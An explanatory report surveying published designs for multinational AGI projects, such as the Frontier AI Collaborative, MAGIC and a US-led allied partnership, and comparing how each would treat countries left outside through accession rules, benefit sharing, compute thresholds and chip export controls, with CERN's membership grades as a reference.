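# How published proposals for joint AGI projects treat non-member countries

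## What a joint AGI project is and why its treatment of outsiders matters

In a joint AGI project, several governments together sponsor and oversee an effort to build frontier AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and AGI means a system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have published designs for such projects. Many borrow from organisations in which states share the cost of a large technical undertaking, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

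Joint AGI projects would usually leave out far more countries than they include. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, nine countries found the project and more than 180 start outside it. How the project treats outsiders is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects whether the project can work at all, because outsiders control some of what it needs and could steal what it most needs to protect.

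### What counts as a joint project

Forethought counts a project as joint only if several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee it. A company that two states subsidize but neither oversees would not qualify.

Definitions of AGI vary. Forethought counts a system as AGI only if it does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. An earlier companion paper, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), requires performance equal to the most capable humans but doesn't consider cost. The difference matters to outsiders whenever a promise depends on the date of AGI. Forethought's draft treaty, for instance, delays the permanent arrangements until up to five years after AGI, but no later than 2045. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

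The same literature also describes other kinds of institution, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts by function. Its Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, while companies went on building the models. Its AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models to study how to make AI safe. A third body would gather experts to agree on the risks and opportunities. Of the four, this report covers only the Frontier AI Collaborative, because only it would develop and distribute cutting-edge AI. A country that stays outside a regulator escapes some rules, but it may lack the technology itself if it is outside the project that develops it.

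A treaty that halts development is also different from a joint project, since it forbids large training runs and produces no system. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) combines the two by proposing one facility that builds advanced AI and a moratorium on building it anywhere else.

The popular label "CERN for AI" covers several kinds of project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists versions that would supply computing power to any large AI research project, work on public goods such as clean energy, or study AI safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a project that builds very large computing clusters and trains frontier models on the path to AGI.

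### What the project needs from outside

A few governments can decide who trains large models because the supply of AI chips is so concentrated. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5.

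Talent is more widely spread. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 who come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who have left those countries, such as a French researcher who has spent a career in California. The figure therefore gives little indication of how many of the researchers whom other countries might call home would come.

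The same authors project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the cluster that runs it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Belfield estimates that a run around 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips, 5 gigawatts of electricity (the demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. This estimate assumes that adding computing power will keep producing better models, and Belfield concedes that the case for pooling money weakens if it doesn't.

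This spending produces a file containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. In September 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company had reached the third of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American think tank. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but stopping spies from a capable state requires a higher level.

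Most designs that offer outsiders a model would do so through API access, a safer arrangement in which users send requests over a network and the owner keeps the weights. The owner can slow the service down or cut it off, and Abecassis and colleagues add that it could copy sensitive data that passes through. They describe a country without frontier AI as choosing between "dependency" on foreign systems and the "weakness" of going without. A promise of access may reduce that weakness while making the country more dependent.

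Most designs that call for restraint from outsiders measure it with a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model whose training uses more than a set amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hausenloy and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to limits on data or algorithms because chips are physical and easy to detect. Belfield's reason is that regulators can count the operations before training but often learn what a model can do only afterwards.

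The proposed limits differ widely. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a ban above 10^24 FLOP, Belfield treats 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and Forethought would require permission above 10^27. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times the lowest limit and a fiftieth of the highest. A fixed limit would also allow more capable systems over time, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time, and Forethought would let the project change its limit, so a country that accepts either limit also accepts later changes to it.

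### What an excluded state can do

Suppose the United States founded a project with a few allies and left out the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could withhold those machines or threaten to supply China instead. It could join other excluded countries in a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI" in Forethought's phrase, which might neglect safety to catch up. Its intelligence service could also try to steal the project's model weights.

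Forethought lists nearly all of these moves, along with cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and admits that many look far-fetched today. They become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close and that whoever gets it first could leave them powerless. Some of the threats are also easier to carry out than others. A government can withhold a machine with a single decision, but building a rival takes years and most of the inputs above. In the 1960s, European governments considered building a competitor to the American-led satellite network but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology. Forethought proposes making sure that non-participants "actively benefit", so that they have something to lose by stealing or racing.

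### Six ways to treat a non-member

The designs draw on a small stock of arrangements, and one design may use several.

- Under open accession, any state that accepts the terms can join. Hausenloy and colleagues want an early and credible commitment to this.
- Under accession by invitation, the existing members choose whom to admit.
- A lower membership tier gives a state fewer rights, often for a smaller payment, as the partner levels of the F-35 fighter programme do.
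- An observer seat lets a state attend and receive information without a vote.
- Benefits without membership can include money, API access or research results, usually in return for restraint. Forethought calls a country that keeps such a bargain a non-member "in good standing".
- Trade exclusion means that members refuse to sell the outsider chips or AI products. Belfield would withhold the best chips from states that stay out of an international inspection regime.

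The last two tend to appear together, because an offer of benefits is harder to refuse when the alternative is a closed market.

### How CERN grades its participants

CERN has had grades of membership for decades. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associate members. CERN's *Member States' Contributions* sets their combined payments for 2026 at about 1.28 billion Swiss francs (CHF), of which associates pay 3.5 percent.

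| Grade | Who holds it | Payment | Voice in the Council | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 25 states | CHF 1,232 million together in 2026 | One vote each | All existing members, unanimously |
| Associate member | 11 states | CHF 44 million in 2026 from ten of them (no figure for Chile) | A seat except at closed sessions; no vote | The Council |
| Observer state | Japan, United States | At least CHF 25 million to the current collider upgrade, for observer status in that project | May speak, on restricted items only where they concern its project; no vote | Two-thirds of all members |
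| Cooperation agreement only | China, Canada, South Korea and about 40 others | Project by project | None | CERN and the state concerned |

CERN members pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Germany, which pays CHF 252 million, has the same vote as Estonia, which pays CHF 2 million. India, an associate member, has no vote, although it pays CHF 19 million, more than each of eleven full members.

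Associates pay for a limited share of CERN's practical benefits. According to *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (2017) by Tsesmelis, then the laboratory's head of relations with associates and non-members, an associate pays at least a tenth of what it would owe as a full member, and never less than CHF 1 million a year. In return, its nationals can take fixed-term posts and its firms can bid for contracts, up to a ceiling that reflects the state's payment. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists five associates, including Ukraine and Pakistan, as having reached that ceiling for supply contracts in 2026.

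CERN admits countries slowly and selectively. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* lets any one member block a new one. Applicants also need a solid base in particle physics and a sufficiently developed industry. An AI project with similar tests would turn away most of the countries that cannot build AI themselves. Even Ireland, a well-qualified neighbour, waited sixteen months. According to CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of Ireland as an Associate Member State* (2025), Ireland applied in November 2023, a task force examined the application, and the Council voted to admit it in March 2025.

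Observer status at CERN also requires a contribution. Japan had promised equipment worth CHF 23 million for the collider upgrade, CHF 2 million less than required, so it added the difference in cash and was granted observer status (CERN 2024). The CERN Council can also suspend that status, as it did with Russia's in March 2022.

Belfield stresses that the analogy is limited because CERN's research has no significant military use, so rivals can work there together. An observer at an AGI project's technical discussions might take home information of military value.

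### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Ho and colleagues describe the Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI.
- October 2023: Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, a single consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI.
- September 2024: Belfield drafts a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, and publishes it in July 2025.
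- January 2025: Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, design a European-led institution for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.
- 2025: The Open Global Investment model opens AGI companies to shareholders around the world. It stretches the definition of a joint project, since companies do the building.
- November 2025: Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI capabilities but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone.
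- January 2026: Forethought sets out an "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation of the 1960s.

All of these are papers by researchers or think tanks, and governments have negotiated none of them. Some of the writers have ties to government or the AI industry. Ho's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government helped write the Blueprint. Forethought's draft treaty looks the most official, but a single author wrote it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the related research as unfinished work that the group does not plan to continue.

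A government outside the founding group would still want to know the same things about each proposal: who founds the project, how others can join and who decides, what a country receives if it stays out and what it must do or give up in return, and whether there is a seat for observers. Some of the proposals leave one or more of these questions open, and an outsider cannot safely assume either a favorable or an unfavorable answer.

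## The Frontier AI Collaborative: access for countries that do not build AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative is meant for countries that cannot afford to train a frontier model. Ho and colleagues propose that it obtain advanced AI and distribute it, either by developing systems itself or by contracting with companies that already have them. They lean towards contracting because development is so expensive. A Collaborative that only bought access would resemble a joint purchasing scheme more than a joint AGI project, and its members might have little influence over how the companies trained their models.

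### Serving people whom companies neglect

Ho and colleagues give several reasons why private companies may serve poorer countries badly. A model may work poorly in the local language or reflect foreign values. Companies that fear imitation may restrict what outside developers can do with a model, which can prevent socially useful applications. A model may also cost too much. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

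The Collaborative would pool money from member states and international development programmes. It would use the money to acquire or adapt suitable systems, offer them at fair prices, and pay for education and infrastructure. Local businesses, charities and governments would help it find out what people need.

### Giving governments a reason not to race

Ho and colleagues call the Collaborative's other purpose more speculative. It could offer safe and powerful AI to a government that might otherwise race to build its own, if that government joined a governance regime, for example by regulating AI more strictly or limiting military development. The government would then lose less by falling behind. Dennis and colleagues add that a state might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky race, if it believed the benefits would be shared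 as promised.

The Collaborative could also use its technology defensively. Its experts could study threats before they arose from other developers' systems, and its models could find and fix security flaws in critical infrastructure.

But sharing technology could also encourage racing. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical models in which sharing narrows the gap between the leader and a weaker state. The weaker state then has a better chance of winning, so it may join a race it would otherwise have avoided. This danger seems greater if the Collaborative shares the means of training models than if it lets countries use finished ones.

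### What the borrowed models would ask of recipients

Ho and colleagues name four institutions as inspiration but do not say which institution's rules the Collaborative should copy. The rules differ a great deal, so how a country was treated would depend on which institution the founders followed.

Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, selects them by income. In 2026 a country becomes eligible if its national income per person is at most $2,300. Fifty-six countries can apply for new vaccines, including some that have recently risen above the limit. Governments pay part of the cost from the start and a larger part as their countries grow richer. Countries above the limit lose financial support after an eight-year transition. Gavi also uses advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. The Collaborative could use one to get a company to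 build a model for a neglected language.

An income test does not screen for what a government might do with powerful AI. North Korea and Syria are both on Gavi's 2026 list. According to Dennis and colleagues, neither country had access to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in January 2025, because the companies did not offer them there.

The Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. According to the Global Fund's *Constituencies*, donors hold ten of the twenty votes on its board, and "implementer" groups, which represent the places and people that use the money, hold the other ten. If the Collaborative copied this board, countries that paid little would help decide how to spend its budget.

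The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fuel bank comes closest to the idea of giving states less reason to build a technology themselves. The bank holds low-enriched uranium (LEU) for power stations in case a country's normal supply fails. The IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* requires that a country have no other way to obtain fuel, accept IAEA inspections, and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of nuclear material.

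Rauf (2015), writing for the Arms Control Association, describes further conditions in the IAEA's model supply agreement. The recipient may use the fuel only at the power station that has run short, and never for any military purpose. It may not enrich the fuel further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement, and it takes on liability for accidents. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls. A recipient does not have to give up enriching uranium in its own plants, but the bank is meant to make such plants less attractive by making foreign fuel more reliable.

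When the bank was being founded, some supplier states wanted the IAEA to ask for their consent before it passed their uranium to another country. The IAEA's staff objected because a supplier's veto would make the guarantee less credible. A Collaborative that contracted with American AI companies could face the same demand from the companies or their government. The supplier might then refuse a recipient that had met all of the Collaborative's conditions.

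The oldest of the four models, the Atomic Development Authority, would have required much more. The United States proposed it to the United Nations in June 1946 in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities and licensed the rest. It would have leased "denatured" material, altered to make it harder to use in a bomb, for peaceful work. States would have renounced nuclear weapons, and none could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have stopped making bombs only once the system of control was working. The plan failed to gain acceptance and a nuclear arms race followed, according to HISTORY.com's *The United States presents the Baruch Plan* (2009). An AI version would require even the leading countries to give up independent development, a condition that Ho and colleagues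 do not set for their Collaborative.

### Can access be both wide and safe?

Many people would be unable to use a model even if access were free. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Ho and colleagues therefore want the Collaborative to invest in education, infrastructure and local businesses. They expect this to be expensive and doubt whether an AI organisation would promote development better than existing programmes do.

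The other main obstacle is that powerful AI is dual-use. A model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Wider distribution gives thieves more opportunities to copy the weights, and rivals can train an imitation on a model's answers. Ho and colleagues would address these risks with a clear mandate and restrictions on moving the weights. They also consider excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only states that join a governance regime, though either rule would make access safer by giving it to fewer countries.

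The conflict is mildest for narrow tools. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and with applications for health, farming and public services, which carry fewer dual-use risks. A Collaborative that distributed only these could serve many countries without giving them the most dangerous capabilities.

General-purpose models are harder to share. Dennis and colleagues discuss "structured access", in which developers use a model through an API that limits how far they can change its behaviour. This makes rules on use easier to enforce. But Ho and colleagues cite limited access as one reason to create the Collaborative, since local developers may need to work more deeply with a model to adapt it. Publishing the weights would solve that problem, but nobody could recall them if the model proved dangerous.

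Structured access is also a weak substitute for a national AI programme. A government that wants its own AI because it fears foreign pressure has little reason to stop building if the provider can cut off its access. The Collaborative therefore looks more likely to succeed in its development work than in calming rivalry between states. Ho and colleagues similarly think the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread benefits, but find it unclear whether it would be viable as a holder of controlled technology.

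### Why a small club may struggle to grow

In discussing their standard-setting body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, Ho and colleagues warn that countries with similar views may form a "governance club" because a small group decides faster, but may then find it harder to enlist others. Ho and colleagues give no example of this happening with AI, but it is plausible because a country that joins late must accept rules that others wrote.

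They also mention, as a contrasting case, that many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, follow its standards because they consider them to be in their own interest. An AI club could give outside countries more reason to follow its standards by offering access to models, possibly through the Collaborative. It could also restrict imports of AI from countries without a safety certificate, much as states refuse flights from places that lack international aviation certification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats shared AI technology as a way to persuade countries behind the frontier to sign an agreement.

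The warning applies to the Collaborative if membership of a safety regime becomes a condition of access. A country could then need approval from a group it did not help found before it could use AI intended for underserved societies.

### Members, recipients and their promises

Ho and colleagues do not name any founders for the Collaborative, although they expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead their proposed AI Safety Project. They also leave it unclear whether the recipient countries are members. In one passage the Collaborative takes money from "member states" and consults "beneficiary governments", which suggests two groups, but in another it studies the needs of "member countries", which suggests that recipients are members too. Hausenloy and colleagues state more clearly that their consortium would share benefits among participating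 member states.

Ho and colleagues do not describe an admission procedure, voting rule or observer seat for the Collaborative. They give stricter regulation and limits on military AI as examples of what a country might promise, but do not decide whether every recipient must accept them. They also do not say who would judge that a state had non-peaceful aims. These omissions may be reasonable in a paper that surveys four possible institutions, but a government could not use the paper to work out how the Collaborative would treat it.

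### Later work on sharing the benefits

Dennis and colleagues describe more fully what a recipient might get. They define international AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and they distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access to models and sharing money.

| What a country receives | Examples | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
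|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | It can build systems for local needs | One resource may be of little use without the others |
| Access to finished models | Applications, APIs, downloadable weights | It avoids most of the development cost | Wider access makes misuse easier |
| Money | Company profits, tax revenue, dividends from a global fund | It can spend the money on anything | Companies and governments may refuse to pay |

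Ho and colleagues focus on access to models, supported by education and infrastructure. Sharing money as well matters because a government can receive it without receiving any dangerous capability. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Forethought's later design would reserve equity for outside countries.

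The record of foreign aid gives poorer countries reason to doubt such promises. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Dennis and colleagues also consider the argument that benefit sharing might be unnecessary because markets already spread AI quickly. They point to falling prices and to free models that people in over 150 countries have downloaded. This argument is stronger for everyday uses than for running a service at scale, where usage fees add up.

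Dennis and colleagues also partly address what recipients might have to promise. A provider could require safety audits, reports on how recipients use shared computing power, or monitoring devices in the chips. It could also forbid recipients from developing competing models or require them to use only its cloud service. These last two conditions would keep recipients dependent on the provider, even if it described the arrangement as help.

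Providers also need to make promises, which Ho and colleagues barely discuss. A country that builds public services on a foreign model might later have to change its policies under threat of losing access. A powerful state could also restrict trade in technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to lift the restrictions as a "benefit". Dennis and colleagues call for credible assurances against such conduct but do not design them. The IAEA fuel bank offers one solution, because the agency owns the uranium before anyone needs it. An AI equivalent would have to hold the model weights itself, which would make it a target for theft.

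Dennis and colleagues leave the division of benefits to future negotiations, which could give states equal shares, shares based on population, or larger shares if they are poorer. They suggest the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a possible forum, partly because so many countries have been absent from other initiatives. The United Nations sampled seven major AI governance initiatives outside its own system and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

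More recent work does not settle who should be a member either. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing money and technology with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient states need to have in place first, which responds to the concern about education and infrastructure.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. The paper treats this claim as separate from a right to help govern the technology, and it gives no detailed plan for distributing the benefits. If the argument is right, people keep their claim even when their government refuses to join a safety regime. The Collaborative could still deny such a government access to its most powerful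 models, but it would need another way to help the people who live there.

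## MAGIC: a single consortium with a restricted research circle

The Frontier AI Collaborative would bring AI to countries that cannot build it. Three months later, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would give one secure laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Any country could join the ban, but the laboratory would admit few people, so a government could sign the treaty, enforce it at home and still have no access to the research.

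### How members would enforce the monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two limits on the size of training runs. National regulators would monitor and audit runs above the lower limit and forbid runs above the higher one. To enforce the ban, governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent chips to almost all AI companies, to refuse runs above the higher limit. The cloud companies already track the size of runs for business reasons, so Hausenloy and colleagues think governments would need no new domestic monitoring system. Signatories would also check one another's enforcement of the ban.

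These rules would miss a developer that bought its own chips. In 2023 most companies worldwide could buy Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, and nobody tracked where the chips went. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. They expect that number to grow as chips become cheaper and more powerful. Members would therefore keep a directory of chips and control exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

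The laboratory would move slowly. It would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to match their abilities with designs whose safety it could prove. If it succeeded, it would gradually build more capable systems, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A company would find it hard to wait while its competitors carried on, which is much of the case for a monopoly. But countries that had signed in the hope of benefits would also have to wait for them.

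### What each state would give and get

The authors do not define grades of membership, but their terms would put states in three different positions.

| | Signatory with scientists in the laboratory | Signatory without access to the research | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Enforce the ban, check other signatories, control chip exports | The same | None under the treaty |
| Research | Its scientists take part; other researchers at home see vetted results | Vetted results only | No promise |
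| Benefits | An equitable share of discoveries and economic gains | The same | No promise |
| AI chips | Available while it keeps the rules | The same | Export controls on chips, designs and equipment |

A state would gain less than one might expect from having scientists in the laboratory. Researchers would work in separate compartments, with strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. A French researcher could not come home and teach what she had learned at MAGIC, as a French physicist can after working at CERN. Her government might still find out informally how close the laboratory was to AGI, which could be valuable in itself.

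Hausenloy and colleagues also want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries. They worry that safety research can make AI more dangerous. For instance, MAGIC might find a way to get the same ability out of a much smaller "black box", a model whose workings nobody understands, which would make the system easier to control. But anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and get far more capable ones.

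The MAGIC proposal describes any advanced AI development outside the consortium as illegal. But a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, so a country that did not sign would break no promise by training a large model. The chip controls would have to stop it, and they are much less selective than the ban. The ban covers only very large training runs, and the proposal stresses that work on narrow systems, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue. Developers use the same chips for many smaller systems, however, so a country that could not import them would lose more than the chance to build AGI. The proposal includes no exemption from the chip controls for harmless uses.

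A non-signatory might still rent chips in a member's data centres, since the cloud companies would have to refuse only the largest runs. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to halt AI development, would let members prevent this by barring non-parties from renting chips and even from using AI models through APIs.

Signing would not guarantee a supply of chips either. MAGIC's members would apply the same export controls to a signatory that broke the rules.

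### Who would work in the laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including more countries may make the laboratory less secure. Their solution is to let many states take part in the moratorium but few people take part in the most advanced research. A selection process would consider four things:

- whether the candidate has the necessary expertise
- conflicts of interest
- security checks
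- international representation, as far as possible

These criteria apply to people rather than states, so no government would be entitled to a place. A country with few AI experts would have to rely mainly on the criterion of international representation, the only one stated with a qualification. Security checks could disadvantage whole countries, because investigators need access to a candidate's records and former colleagues, which a hostile government may refuse.

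The compromise makes some sense, because a government can police its own data centres without seeing the laboratory's models. Adding signatories makes the ban more effective, while giving more people access to the research increases the risk of leaks. But governments with nobody inside the laboratory would have to trust that it was working safely and not giving some members an advantage. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose inspectors or observers who could reassure these governments.

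The MAGIC paper mentions two variations that might spread participation more widely. MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The paper suggests this mainly because a single centre might stifle new ideas, but a network would also let more countries host part of the project, though there would be more sites to guard. MAGIC could also run a "compute bank", which would let people use its computing power remotely while it monitored what they did. The paper does not say whether researchers from every signatory could use it.

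If there is only one site, the MAGIC paper suggests putting it in a neutral and secure country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

### Why accept the ban without the research?

Hausenloy and colleagues answer that a state without access would still benefit economically and would be safer. They expect the first benefits to be scientific advances made with narrow AI, such as successors to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, or even a cure for cancer. Sharing these advances with another country costs little or nothing, so every member could have them. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members could use them to automate a large part of their economies and would share the gains.

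The MAGIC paper also argues that developing countries have little power over foreign AI companies today and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. MAGIC would let them influence how AI develops.

Safety is a weaker reason for a country to sign than to want others to sign, because a ban that prevented a catastrophe would protect everyone, including people in countries that had refused to join. Discoveries would also be hard to keep within the membership. Medical findings spread once published, and few governments would want to defend denying a cancer cure to patients whose leaders had not signed a treaty. General-purpose AI would give members a more exclusive benefit, but the laboratory might never build it safely. A country that stayed out would lose access to chips much sooner, and for many governments that threat would probably matter more than the promised benefits.

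Some countries would also give up more than others by signing. A country with no company able to train a model above the limit would lose almost nothing at first, while one with a promising AI company would lose its chance to catch up with the leaders and might get no place in the laboratory in return. Countries would give up more as MAGIC lowered the limit and the ban covered smaller projects.

### What the sketch leaves out

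Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries with most of the world's advanced AI development would first impose national moratoriums. These would form the basis of a treaty creating MAGIC. Powerful states, possibly including China, could champion the project with an initial coalition, but they would have to make "early credible commitments" that all other nations could take part.

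The authors do not explain what would make such a commitment credible, and they leave out most of the rules that a government would want to read before signing:

- **Accession.** They give no procedure for joining, and do not say whether existing members could reject an applicant.
- **Voting.** They do not say how members would make decisions, such as when to lower the limit or allow the laboratory to build a more capable system.
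- **Benefits.** They promise "equitable" distribution but give no formula for it.
- **Selection.** They do not say who would apply the four criteria or hear an appeal from a rejected candidate.
- **Compliance.** Nobody has the stated job of deciding that a signatory has broken the rules, although that decision could cost it its supply of chips.
- **Observers.** They offer no observer seat to states that are unsure about joining.

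The missing voting rules matter most to signatories outside the laboratory, because the proposal sets no upper limit on what MAGIC itself may build. Another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, does set a limit. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, its Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, but no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a government that distrusted the laboratory would at least know its limit.

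MAGIC describes one possible scenario in a few pages and explicitly sets aside political feasibility and legal detail, so it would be unfair to criticise it for lacking a full set of rules. It usefully distinguishes between who has to obey a limit and who gets to do the research, which many designs treat as one question of membership.

But the sketch depends on countries accepting that distinction, so its feasibility matters. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes the general objection that the joint laboratories that would do most for safety, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. MAGIC is close to that description. The essay instead recommends a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspection body.

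*International Agreements on AI Safety* also proposes a treaty without a privileged laboratory, in which every developer above the limit would face the same oversight and an international institute would get no exemption. Its conclusions on incentives are more favourable to MAGIC, because it rates benefit sharing and trade as more promising ways to attract signatories than joint research. Under MAGIC, a signatory without access to the laboratory would still get a share of the benefits and keep its access to chips. It would lack only joint research, which the review considers the weaker incentive.

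### What changed for outsiders in later versions

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, developed the idea further in a paper from October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The current edition, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), proposes more pressure on countries to join. Besides controlling chip exports, members could use sanctions to persuade others to sign, and diplomatic measures to stop non-signatories from developing AI smarter than humans. The paper does not specify these measures.

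It also offers more to countries that do join. They would get technical expertise from MAGIC, and the laboratory would house leading scientists "from all signatory countries". Taken literally, this means every signatory would have someone inside the laboratory. Miotti does not explain how this fits with strict security, or what would happen if a country had no suitable candidate.

MAGIC would have more power over its members as well. It would set two limits on training. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher limit, and developers would have to prove that their systems were safe above the lower one. National regulators would need MAGIC's certification to supervise work between the two. Governments would also build a "kill switch" to stop training runs or withdraw models already in use. Miotti suggests drills, such as having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Unless a drill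 was limited to one country, it would also interrupt service for people whose governments had no say in it.

Miotti's timetable gave most countries little part in writing the rules. One major country would impose a national limit and draft the treaty. Other governments would see the draft at a second summit, six months after Britain's. Most of the major AI powers would sign within a year, but that deadline passed in November 2024 without a treaty.

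The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) fills one of MAGIC's largest gaps by specifying how countries would join. Any state could join by depositing a document with the United Nations Secretary-General, and no existing member could block it. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, and a state could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

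One drawback of the low threshold for entry into force is that two countries with no AI industry could bring the treaty into force, and it would then bind only them. It would also restrict them more than MAGIC's ban on training would, because parties would have to prohibit the possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, including GPT-4. The first two members could have to give up AI models that everyone else continued to use.

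The draft is more favorable to countries that stayed out than either version of MAGIC. It has no clause restricting their access to chips, although parties could not transfer a forbidden AI system to them. Parties would work to distribute the benefits of safe AI "globally", whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would distribute them among signatories. But parties would promise only to cooperate in good faith on this, with no amounts or deadlines. Miotti also leaves the international agency, which would do the research and enforce the treaty, to later negotiations, so the draft does not specify who could work there.

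*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries immediately adopt national measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undermining those measures, and work on the science of transformative AI under human control would come last. An outsider would therefore face restrictions well before there was much to share. The paper calls for countries to coordinate their response rather than for some to impose it on the rest, but its executive summary contains no terms for a country that declines to take part. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (2025), a critique written for a ControlAI policy exercise, Giftson T concluded that the plan needed more incentives for states to sign.

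## Projects led by the United States and its allies

Miotti's draft treaty would let any state join by depositing a document, whereas Belfield's proposal starts with a short list of allies. The "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI" would bring together the American government, allied liberal democracies, and the leading Western AI and chip companies to train frontier models. The United States would make the decisions and gain the most from the results.

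Belfield ranks this partnership against a project run by companies and a project run by one country. The partnership comes first on five of seven properties, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. The top ranking for legitimacy is the most doubtful, because Belfield defines a legitimate process partly as one that "broadly distributes the benefits of advanced AI", and the paper includes very little about how benefits would reach countries outside the partnership.

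### Who is on the list

Belfield names Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as likely participants. Participating companies could include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

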